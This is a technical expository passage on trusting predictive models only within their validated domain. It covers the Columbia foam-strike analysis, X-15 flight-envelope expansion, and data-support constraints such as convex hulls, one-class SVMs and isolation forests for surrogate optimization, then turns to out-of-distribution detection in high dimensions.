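The foam projectiles in those experiments had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches. Engineers didn't test anything larger because they didn't believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. The larger of Boeing's two estimates for the foam that hit Columbia, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, is 640 times the maximum test volume. The Board's best estimate, 1,200 cubic inches, is 400 times that maximum.

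| Quantity | Foam test projectiles | Stated range of the equation | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | none | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter or thickness | cylinders up to 3/8 inch, blocks up to 1 inch | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | not listed | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | not listed | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Velocity, feet per second | not listed | up to 810 | about 700 |

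Four quantities had stated ranges, and only the diameter was outside its range, at three times the maximum. An analyst who checked only the equation's ranges could have considered this a modest extrapolation. The diameter range was already generous, extending to twice the thickness of the largest test blocks.

The equation also assumes that doubling every dimension of the projectile doubles the penetration depth. For the same density, velocity and tile, it predicts that the 6-by-20-inch cylinder in the Columbia analysis would penetrate about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder. But a tile stays the same size however large the debris is. The tests had also used single tiles, while a block 20 inches long could hit several at once.

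### What Crater predicted and how the engineers discounted it

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. Damage that deep would have exposed the aluminum underneath to extreme heat during reentry, possibly enough to burn through it.

The engineers had two reasons to doubt this result. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so they regarded it as conservative. Crater also ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the material above it. They concluded that the foam had probably not penetrated the shuttle's skin.

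The first reason relied on Crater's record inside its validation domain. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Crater overpredicted damage within its validated limits but that its precision outside them was unknown, so the engineers had no grounds for assuming that the true damage there was smaller than predicted. The second reason was a real physical argument, but nobody had tested it for a block this large.

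The farmer's straight line was also conservative between doses of 0 and 1, but it stopped being conservative just past 1. A record of conservative predictions shows only the direction of the errors under the tested conditions.

Crater dealt only with tiles, but the front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, a different heat-resistant material. Analysts assessed these panels with a similar model, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 using ice cylinders 0.875 inches in diameter and 3.75 inches long. The model predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's path produced one scenario in which the foam struck the panels, at an angle of 21 degrees.

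The analysts discounted this warning too. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis of the panels. The comparison with ice is also of little use for such a large piece of foam. At 1,200 cubic inches and 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, the block weighed about 1.7 pounds, more than 20 times as much as a solid ice cylinder of the size used in the tests.

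The foam did hit the wing's front edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that it breached the wing near panel 8, and that hot air entered through the breach during reentry and melted the wing's structure from inside. In July 2003, investigators used a gas gun to fire a foam block of about the same weight at a panel 8 taken from the shuttle Atlantis, making a hole about 16 inches across. A June test on another panel had produced a crack.

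These tests showed that the engineers were wrong to dismiss the risk to the panels. They don't show whether Crater overestimated the damage to tiles, because the fatal breach was not in the tiles. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against how the engineers discounted the predictions than against the Crater equation.

The foam strike happened to be far outside the tested conditions, and people misused the models' predictions. There was also no optimizer searching through possible debris strikes for one that the models would get wrong.

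The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this strike. He didn't consult the more experienced Boeing engineers who had run or overseen these analyses. More general simulation codes could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because of the time needed to check them against data. Mission managers never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty in the panel analysis.

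Under the current NASA standard, a warning on the Crater result would have to include the fact that the diameter was three times the limit and an assessment of how this affected the prediction. Nobody had the test data to make that assessment.

### Widening the domain in flight

Engineers can extend a validation domain gradually when they can test the real system. Test pilots do this with a new aircraft's *flight envelope*, the combinations of speed, altitude and maneuvering load at which it can fly safely. In *flight-envelope expansion*, the crew starts at conditions where the predictions are most trustworthy. Engineers compare measurements from each flight with the predictions, update their models if necessary, and decide whether to approve the next small step.

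One of the main dangers is *flutter*, a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the structure and can tear it apart within seconds. At each test speed, the crew shakes the aircraft slightly and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If it lasts longer than predicted, they investigate before allowing a higher speed. Flutter can begin abruptly, so the speed increases have to get smaller as the aircraft approaches the predicted limit.

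The X-15, an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, is a well-documented example. In 1961 its top speed rose from Mach 4.43 (4.43 times the speed of sound) in March to 4.95 in May, 5.27 in June, 5.74 in October and 6.04 in November. These flights revealed problems that engineers could fix before going faster. For instance, narrow slots in the front edge of the wing caused hot spots that buckled the skin behind them (Stillwell, *X-15 Research Results*, 1965), so engineers covered the slots.

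A later X-15 flight shows what can happen when the steps are too large. By 1967, one of the planes had flown faster than Mach 6 without a ramjet, but only to just under Mach 5 with a dummy ramjet attached. On its next flight, in October, it carried the dummy ramjet to Mach 6.7. Shock waves around the ramjet concentrated the heat and burned holes in the fin that held it. The pilot landed safely, but the plane never flew again.

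Like algorithms that resize their search region after each check, envelope expansion needs new measurements at every step, and the early steps have to be safe even if a prediction is wrong. The Columbia engineers couldn't take measurements this way during the mission, but in the years before it, NASA could have fired larger and larger pieces of foam at tiles and wing panels.

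## Boundaries drawn around data: boxes, convex hulls and one-class classifiers

Flight tests let engineers choose which conditions to try next. People who optimize with an existing dataset usually can't, so they have to draw the permitted region around the points they already have.

To use the region in a search, they write it as one or more inequalities and add these to the problem's other requirements, such as a budget. For the farmer, x ≤ 1 would be enough. With several inputs, the boundary can take many shapes, and one that follows the data closely may make the search much slower. Most studies below minimize instead of maximizing, so the harmful errors are predictions that are too low.

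### Boxes

A box limits each input to the range between its smallest and largest values in the data. It needs only two inequalities per input and adds almost no computation to the search.

Boxes, like the ranges given for engineering correlations, allow untested combinations of values. For example, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wine from chemical measurements, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. In the data, more acidic wines tend to have a lower pH, as expected from chemistry, but the wine they found had both high acidity and high pH.

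A box also excludes any point that is even slightly beyond the range of a single input, however accurate the model is there.

### Convex hulls

A point is in the convex hull of the data if it is a weighted average of data points:

**x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N**, where every λ is at least 0 and they add up to 1

Suppose the farmer now varies water as well as fertilizer and has tried the (fertilizer, water) pairs (1, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 4). The box includes (4, 1), a lot of fertilizer with little water. The hull excludes it because no trial used less water than fertilizer, so no average of the trials does either.

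In the engine design problem, Yang and colleagues wanted to minimize a weighted sum of nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide emissions over a 25-minute drive. The optimizer chose one compression ratio for the whole drive and the fuel injection and engine speed for each second, and the engine had to deliver enough torque throughout. The neural network was trained on 64 recorded trips. The search found negative emissions even though a box limited each input to its recorded range, because the optimizer chose combinations of fuel and speed that were inside the box but far from any data.

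When Yang and colleagues constrained the inputs to the hull, the solutions resembled the recorded trips. Forbidding negative emissions would have been a weaker fix, because a prediction just above zero could be as wrong and much harder to notice. But the hull may have excluded the true minimum. Yang and colleagues suggest alternating between optimizing the surrogate and running the original simulation at the solution.

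The empty regions inside a hull can be holes in the data, gaps between clusters, or the space inside a curved cloud of points. A single stray measurement can stretch the hull. The hull also excludes everything beyond the outermost points, so Maragno and colleagues enlarge it to let the solution lie up to a chosen distance ε outside the original. In many dimensions, hulls exclude nearly all new data. Even in two dimensions, a hull can miss most of the distribution, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out. For instance, if nearly all the probability is on the rim of a disk, a polygon through sampled rim points touches the rim only at those points.

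Calculating every face of a hull becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The weighted-average formula avoids this but adds one unknown, λ, for each data point, so Maragno and colleagues start with a small subset of the data and add points only while they improve the solution. In their synthetic experiments, the solution time barely changed as the dataset grew. A hull can also make the search easier. In the engine problem, it confined the optimizer to a thin region of a very uneven landscape.

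Maragno and colleagues also propose clustering the data and drawing a separate hull around each cluster. The optimizer can search the hulls one at a time and keep the best result, or search them together using a yes-or-no variable for each cluster. This excludes the gaps between clusters, but each hull still includes any empty space left by a hole or curve in its cluster. The allowed region depends on how the clustering method divides the data, and it may exclude points between clusters where the model is accurate.

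### One-class support vector machines

A classifier usually learns from examples of two classes. Here all the examples are inside the region, so people use a *one-class classifier*, which learns a boundary from those alone. A common choice is the one-class support vector machine (SVM). It maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, then looks for a flat boundary that separates the data from the origin. Training solves this problem:

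**minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νN) Σ ξᵢ**, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the boundary's direction, and the boundary lies a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. A small ‖w‖ and a large ρ push it out toward the data. Each ξᵢ measures how far data point i falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and the last term penalizes these violations.

Nobody has to calculate φ. With the usual choice of mapping, a new point x is inside the region if

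**Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) ≥ ρ**

Each term is a bump centered on a data point, and x is inside the boundary if the bumps' total height at x is large enough. Only data points on or outside the boundary, called *support vectors*, have a nonzero αᵢ.

The user chooses ν and γ. At most a fraction ν of the training points can end up outside the boundary, and at least a fraction ν must be support vectors. With ν = 0.03, the classifier can treat up to 3% of the data as outliers, so a few stray points don't stretch the region as they would a hull. Some of the excluded points may be good data, however.

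γ controls the width of the bumps. One unit away from its center, a bump still has 78% of its height if γ is 0.25 but only 2% if γ is 4. A large γ therefore gives a tight boundary that may break up into islands around individual points. A small γ gives a smooth boundary that may cover real holes. (Schweidtmann and colleagues describe the effect of γ the other way around, which doesn't fit their own formula.)

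γ is hard to choose well because there are no outside points to test the boundary on. Schweidtmann and colleagues lower it until the number of support vectors stops falling much. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tries nine combinations of ν and γ and keeps the one that places the training data furthest inside the boundary on average. Both methods use only the training data.

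### Hull and classifier on eight datasets

Schweidtmann and colleagues compared the convex hull with the one-class SVM on eight two-dimensional datasets of different shapes, each with some noisy outliers. The true objective was a test function with several peaks and valleys. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, then minimized its prediction within the hull and within the classifier's boundary. The true values below were calculated from their predictions and errors, using the test function's formula to determine the sign of each error.

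| Shape of data | Hull: predicted | Hull: error | Hull: true | Classifier: predicted | Classifier: error | Classifier: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | −5.2 | 8.52 | 3.3 | −4.3 | 0.11 | −4.4 |
| Two circles | −5.1 | 3.65 | −1.5 | −4.8 | 0.01 | −4.8 |
| Box | −5.4 | 2.14 | −3.3 | −4.5 | 0.07 | −4.4 |
| Box with hole | −6.4 | 1.65 | −4.7 | −4.8 | 0.70 | −4.1 |
| Circle with hole | −5.0 | 0.41 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.02 | −4.6 |
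| Two ovals | −3.5 | 0.13 | −3.4 | −3.5 | 0.13 | −3.4 |
| Oval | −4.6 | 0.13 | −4.5 | −4.3 | 0.14 | −4.4 |
| Second box | −4.2 | 0.05 | −4.2 | −3.8 | 0.05 | −3.8 |

The hull did worst on the banana, where the solution was at the edge of the hull but outside the data. The network predicted −5.2 there, and the true value was about 3.3. The hull also did badly on the first box, because outliers had stretched the hull into an area with little data.

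On the last three datasets, the two methods had almost the same errors, and on the two ovals they chose the same point. On the second box, the hull's solution was better and the network had predicted it accurately, but the classifier excluded it.

For the box with a hole, the convex hull's solution had a much larger prediction error than the classifier's, but a better true value. The classifier is clearly the safer choice when the prediction has to be reliable. The points it chose were much better than the hull's on three datasets and noticeably worse on two. All of these results come from one two-dimensional test function.

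### Checking the data for holes

With two inputs, holes in the data are visible on a plot. For more inputs, Schweidtmann and colleagues use *persistent homology*, which detects clusters and holes from the distances between points. It links every pair of points closer than some distance ε and then gradually increases ε. As ε grows, the points join into groups, and rings of linked points form around empty areas, which eventually fill in with links. A gap between groups or a hole that lasts over a wide range of ε is probably a real feature of the data.

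Their full procedure uses the classifier if this check finds holes or separate clusters, and the hull if it doesn't. In the eight datasets, the check found the two holes and the two pairs of clusters. But it can't detect a curved outline, and its results for the banana looked much like those for the plain boxes and the oval. The procedure would therefore have chosen the hull for the banana, where the hull's error was largest, and for the first box, where the error was 2.14.

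Optimizing with the classifier took longer than with the hull, but the choice of solver and formulation affected the solution time more. With the standard formulation, a commercial solver reached its 1,000-second limit on three of the eight classifier problems. Schweidtmann and colleagues' own solver took less than a second on all eight with a *reduced-space* formulation, which searches only over the two inputs instead of treating every intermediate quantity in the network and classifier as another unknown. The same solver took about a tenth of a second or less with the hull.

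### The sulfur recovery unit

Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied the method to data from a refinery unit in Priolo, Italy, that recovers sulfur from waste gas. The unit works best when the gas leaving it contains twice as much hydrogen sulfide as sulfur dioxide. They trained two neural networks on about 9,000 recorded samples to predict these concentrations. The 20 inputs were five gas and air flows, each at the current time and at three earlier times. An approximate version of the homology check found several holes and a separate cluster in the data, so they used the one-class SVM.

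The solver found an air flow with an almost perfect predicted balance in 0.33 seconds. But 19 of the 20 inputs were fixed at values from the plant's records, so it searched along a single line through the 20-dimensional space. Schweidtmann and colleagues tested only one control decision and didn't compare the boundary with a convex hull. They had no physical model of the plant, so they couldn't check whether the chosen air flow would have produced the predicted balance. The example shows that the calculation is fast enough to use with 20 inputs, but not that the boundary made the decision safer.

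### Isolation forests

Shi and colleagues propose a boundary based on an *isolation forest*, a set of decision trees for finding outliers. Each tree repeatedly splits a random sample of the data at random thresholds, for example by whether input 2 is below 0.4. A point far from the others usually ends up alone after fewer splits than a point in a crowd. Every path through a tree ends at a *leaf*, which corresponds to a box in the input space.

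Their constraint requires the solution to be in a leaf deeper than some threshold in every tree. This is stricter than an ordinary isolation forest, which averages the depth over all its trees, so a single tree can exclude a good point by chance. The region consists of boxes, some of which may be partly empty, so it can follow holes and curves only roughly. The optimizer needs a yes-or-no variable for each leaf.

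Shi and colleagues compared several boundaries, which they call trust regions even though they don't move during the search. They used seven test functions with 2 to 10 inputs, ten datasets of 1,000 points for each function, and three types of model, which made 210 problems in total. The baseline search limited each input only to its scaled range, so it was essentially a box. For each boundary, the table shows the share of the gap between the baseline's true result and the true minimum that it closed, and how much it reduced the prediction error.

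| Boundary | Gap closed | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class SVM | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Distance to the nearest data point | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Ellipsoid around the data's center | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Main directions of variation in the data | 21.3% | 23.3% |

The isolation forest gave a better true result than the baseline on 194 problems and a worse one on 15. The convex hull gave a better result on 146 and a worse one on 36. Most isolation forest problems on a four-input function took under two seconds to solve. With the one-class SVM, a general-purpose solver ran for nearly the full 60 minutes on all ten of that function's linear regression problems and proved only two of its solutions optimal.

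The setup favored boundaries that stay near dense data, because the data points were spread around the true minimum. In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed the points closest to the minimum, and the isolation forest still found the best solutions in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model. However, data still surrounded the minimum, so these tests provide little evidence about problems where the best solution is beyond the data.

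A boundary also doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will improve on the best point already in the data. On the ten-input function in the first test, the recorded point with the lowest measured value had an average true value of 63. With a neural network and an isolation forest, the optimizer's solutions averaged 121, which is much worse. With a random forest model, they averaged 58.

### Including the model's output

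All these boundaries depend only on the inputs. Zhu and Burer also use the outputs. They join each measured output to its inputs, draw a hull around the combined points, and require the solution and its predicted output, taken together, to lie inside it. When the problem has other requirements, they normally build the hull only from data points that meet them.

In their example, the true function is (x − 1.75)², and the data are its values at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The surrogate is a straight line fitted to these four points. An ordinary hull allows x from 1 to 3, and the line is lowest at x = 1, where it predicts 0.09 although the measured value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes this point because no weighted average of the data has x = 1 and an output of 0.09. Inside the extended hull, the line is lowest at x = 1.375, where it predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14. The prediction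 error falls from 0.47 to 0.14, and the solution is closer to the true minimum at x = 1.75.

Zhu and Burer's 2025 version reports 37,800 experiments with the same seven functions. For each function, they drew the data either evenly over the whole range or close to the minimum, which gives 14 comparisons. In 13 of them, the extended hull had a lower median prediction error than a box, an ordinary hull and an isolation forest. In a separate test with 20 inputs, the ordinary hull's median error was 9% of the box's, and the extended hull's was 1% of the box's.

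In these experiments, the isolation forest's solutions were closer to the true optimum than the ordinary hull's in 13 of the 14 comparisons, but its predictions were less accurate in 9. It took about 40 seconds to set up each problem, compared with about a second or less for the hulls, and was too slow to include in the 20-input test.

An optimizer can choose a poor solution even where the model predicts accurately. In a made-up pricing problem with two products, the extended hull's median prediction error was 16% of the box's, but the prices it chose were about 17 times as far from the best ones as the box's were. The box, however, broke the limit on demand by more. Allowing solutions slightly outside the extended hull gave the same results as the box at both distances Zhu and Burer tried.

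### How much the boundary changes the answer

The choice of boundary need not depend on computing time. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* uses a validity score between 0 and 1 that decreases with distance from the training data. The optimizer checks the score only at points where it already has to run the neural network, so the constraint adds almost no computing time. The score can come from the network itself, from disagreement among several models, or from the density of the data.

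It is harder to tell whether a boundary is in the right place. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* tests its own method and six others, including the hull, one-class SVM and isolation forest, on artificial regions whose true boundary is known. It scores them on 100,000 random points and finds its method competitive in two dimensions. But an optimizer is a harder test than random points because it may end up in a tiny area that the boundary wrongly includes.

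With real data, there may be no known answer to compare with. In Zhu and Burer's last example, an optimizer sets avocado prices in eight regions of the United States, using a demand model fitted to sales from 2015 to 2022. When the only limit on prices was a $2.00 cap, it set seven of the eight at the cap, although the average recorded price was $1.14. The predicted weekly profit was $45.84 million.

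The predicted profit fell to $39.51 million with a box, $38.02 million with a hull, $34.37 million with an isolation forest and $32.54 million with the extended hull. Zhu and Burer find the last figure plausible because it is only 4.6% above the average recorded revenue of $31.10 million for a comparable week. But the recorded figure is before shipping and waste costs, so the predicted improvement in profit is larger than 4.6%. Nobody knows how many avocados people would have bought at the excluded prices, so the $13 million difference between the highest and lowest predictions could be mostly model error or mostly lost profit.

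## Measuring data support when inputs have many dimensions

Researchers tested most of those boundaries on problems with 20 inputs or fewer. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With that many inputs, it is harder to tell whether a point is close to the data, and a two-dimensional plot is a poor guide.

### Why two-dimensional pictures mislead

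Trimming 5% of a square's width from each side removes 19% of its area. Trimming a 20-dimensional cube the same way removes 88% of its volume, and in 100 dimensions it removes 99.997%. Nearly every point in such a cube is close to the edge in at least one input. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that with data like these, a model has to predict outside the convex hull of its training data even when the new points come from the same source.

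A theorem by Bárány and Füredi (1988) gives an idea of how much data a hull needs. Suppose we draw N points at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends to zero if N stays below

**2^(d/2) / d**

In 100 dimensions this threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) also states that the chance of a new point falling inside the data's convex hull tends to 1 above this threshold, which is too optimistic. The original theorem is about whether every point is a corner of the hull, and a single new point is usually so close to the ball's surface that enclosing it takes far more data.

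Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun also counted how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images. They used three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The share inside the hull fell rapidly as they included more pixels. They repeated the count with random subsets of the 512 features that a neural network trained on ImageNet calculates from each image.

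| Dataset | Inside the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify images outside the convex hull of their training data well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of a model's accuracy. The images may not be far outside, though. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the distance outside the hull at about 27% of the hull's diameter for CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR.

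Hull membership also depends on how we write down the inputs. Suppose the farmer records each dose x as (x, x²). The trials at 0 and 1 become (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their hull is the straight line between them. A dose of 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0.25), which is outside the hull although it is halfway between the two trials. Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where the data lay along a bent path. A single number could specify any position on the path, but the amount of data needed for the hull to contain new points still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path bent through.

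In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied by compressing the data before checking hull membership. He used a second network to reduce the 128 features of some small image classifiers to a few numbers. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and almost all test images then fell inside the training hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare the images inside with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes better than hull membership did. The classifiers made more mistakes on images far from the training data, even inside the hull.

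The convex hull of the training data can also be too loose when an optimizer has many inputs. The hull of a set of photographs, for example, includes the pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a truck photograph, which looks like neither.

### How many samples cover the support

A rule that lets the optimizer go up to a distance ε from any recorded point also needs a lot of data. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a number of points that is enough for these neighborhoods to cover the support. In that paper the recorded points are actions, and the neighborhoods avoid the need to model the behavior policy.

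Their theorem assumes that no part of the support is too thinly populated: a small ball of radius r around any point in it has probability at least C₀r^d. Let r = ε/2, and let M be the number of such balls needed to cover the support. The chance that n random samples all miss a particular ball is at most (1 − C₀r^d)^n, which is less than e^(−nC₀r^d). Adding this up over all M balls, the chance that any ball is empty is at most δ if

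**n ≥ [log M + log(1/δ)] / (C₀r^d)**

When every ball contains a sample, every point in the support is within 2r = ε of one.

For neighborhoods of radius ε = 0.2, with r = 0.1 and C₀ = 1, the leading factor 1/(C₀r^d) is 100 in 2 dimensions and 10^20 in 20. For ε = 0.1, it rises to 400 and about 10^26. Setting C₀ to 1 also understates the factor in 20 dimensions if the data are spread evenly over a unit cube. C₀ is then about 0.8 in 2 dimensions and 2.5 × 10^−8 in 20, because most of a ball centered on a corner is outside the cube.

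Mao and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples, so fewer might be enough. But covering the 20-dimensional unit cube takes at least 3.7 × 10^15 balls of radius 0.2, because each has so little volume.

Real data often have a much lower *intrinsic dimension*, the number of quantities needed to locate a point among the data. If 20 inputs depend on only two underlying quantities, the data lie on a two-dimensional surface. The probability in a small ball then shrinks like r² instead of r^20, and the factor is again about 100. A bent surface causes much less trouble here than it does for a hull, because neighbors on the surface are still close together.

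Even when the data have low intrinsic dimension, an optimizer that can set all 20 inputs separately can leave the surface the data lie on by up to ε in the 18 directions in which they don't vary. Fitting the surrogate to the data does little to control its slope in those directions, so its predictions off the surface can still be wrong.

### Four ways to score a point

*Leverage* comes from linear regression:

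**h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x**

Each row of X contains one data point's inputs, with a 1 added for the constant term, and x has the same form. If the linear model is correct and the measurement noise has variance σ², the variance of the fitted value at x is σ²h(x). For a line through the farmer's trials at 0 and 1, the leverage of dose x is 1 − 2x + 2x². It never exceeds 1 between the trials, but it is 5 at x = 2 and 41 at x = 5. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error at x = 5 is about 0.32. The line's actual error there is 5. The standard error is much smaller because it includes only the effect of measurement noise, not the error from using a straight line.

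*Nearest-neighbor distance* makes no such assumption:

**d(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖**

The distance to the nearest data point can account for holes and curves in the data, but it depends on the units of each input, and irrelevant inputs add to it. Distances also become nearly equal if the data fill a high-dimensional space. The standard deviation of the distance between random points is 48% of the average in a unit square but about 2% in a 1,000-dimensional cube, where the nearest neighbor is hardly closer than any other point.

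A *generative model* estimates the probability density p(x) of the data, and the optimizer can use only points whose density is above some threshold. One common type is the *normalizing flow*, a neural network f that turns each data point into a point z from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian:

**log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|**

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

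*Distance in a learned representation* replaces the raw inputs with features e(x) from a trained network. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

**min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)**

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is their covariance. A departure from μ_c counts more in directions where the features normally vary little.

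### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Density can fail badly as a measure of support, although it seems the most direct one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. On average, the model assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image.

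The house numbers had higher likelihoods as a group, so a few outliers can't explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with two other types of generative model and other pairs of datasets. But a flow trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain this with a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022). Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q the distribution of the foreign data, and p the model. The average log-likelihood of data from P minus that of data from Q is

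**KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)**

H is entropy, which is higher for varied images than for simple ones. Even if the model fits P perfectly, so that KL(P‖p) is zero, the foreign data score higher whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖p). A better density model therefore may not fix the problem.

In 3,072 dimensions, a standard Gaussian has its highest density at the center, but almost every sample is about 55 units away. A point at the center therefore has a higher likelihood than any sample but resembles none of them. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same mechanism for normalizing flows.

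Researchers have proposed many corrections since 2018. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, including dividing by the likelihood under a second model, adjusting for the complexity of the image, and checking whether the likelihood is typical rather than high. It criticizes all of them for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model, but it evaluates batches of inputs, whereas an optimizer often returns a single point.

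Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before calculating its likelihood, and they add more when a separate pretrained network finds less resemblance to the training data. With earlier flows trained on CIFAR-10, a random CIFAR-10 image had less than a 10% chance of scoring above a random image of a house number (an AUROC below 10%, where guessing gives 50%). With the added noise, familiar images generally scored above unfamiliar ones on all ten pairs of datasets that Kim and Yoon tried.

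However, a version that discarded the image and passed only the noise to the flow worked about as well. The information about which images were foreign must therefore have come from the pretrained network, so the method is closer to measuring distance in a learned representation than to measuring density.

Neither training longer nor stopping early reliably helps. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained flows detected out-of-distribution data at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. But Nalisnick and colleagues had found that the house-number images scored higher throughout training.

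### Different inputs with similar features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a classifier learns whatever features help it tell its own classes apart. Nothing in its training leads it to learn features that would identify anything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

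To see how well any feature-based method could do, researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images, though a real detector wouldn't have the foreign ones. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult pair of datasets. Existing methods did worse, largely because irrelevant features added to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but those directions differed for each foreign dataset, so nobody could choose them in advance.

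Li and colleagues also deliberately worsened a density model of image features by making its covariance less accurate, and its detection of foreign images steadily improved. This is partly because how likely a point is to be foreign depends on what the foreign data look like as well as on the density of the familiar data.

A foreign input is a problem for an optimizer only if the surrogate is wrong there, so some of these failures may be harmless. For example, a surrogate that predicts the brightness of a photograph could work well on house numbers. Overlapping features are a more serious problem. If the surrogate makes its prediction from those features, it will give a dog and a cat nearly the same value even when their true values are far apart, and feature distance won't reveal the error.

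### Applicability domains in chemistry and mapping

People in some fields have long compared distance from the data with measured error. Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs) to predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. The OECD (2023) includes "a defined domain of applicability" among its five principles for validating these models. It defines this domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which the model predicts with a given reliability.

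The OECD doesn't prescribe a method for defining the domain, but it wants developers to measure performance within it. It notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the domain it applies to. Regulators also have to assess each prediction separately, because a valid model can still make an unacceptable prediction. They check that the input is correct, that the chemical is inside the domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that the outcome suits its purpose. A second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a reporting format for results based on several predictions.

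One common check is the *Williams plot*. It has leverage on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the standardized residual, which is the prediction error divided by its standard error. Chemists usually draw a vertical line at

**h\* = 3p/n**

where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n the number of training chemicals. This is three times the average leverage. With 5 coefficients and 100 chemicals, h* is 0.15. Horizontal lines, often at plus and minus 3, mark large errors.

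Leverage is a poor guide to a model's errors if many chemicals inside the domain (to the left of h*) have large residuals, or if many outside it (to the right) have small ones. A new chemical without a measured value has no residual, so chemists can use only its leverage.

Mapmakers have a similar problem when they fit a model to a few field samples and use it to predict, say, vegetation across a whole country. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose an *area of applicability*, where the model's cross-validation error should apply on average. Cross-validation means repeatedly fitting the model with part of the data left out and testing it on that part. They scale the inputs, weight each one by its importance in the model, and calculate a dissimilarity index:

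**DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points**

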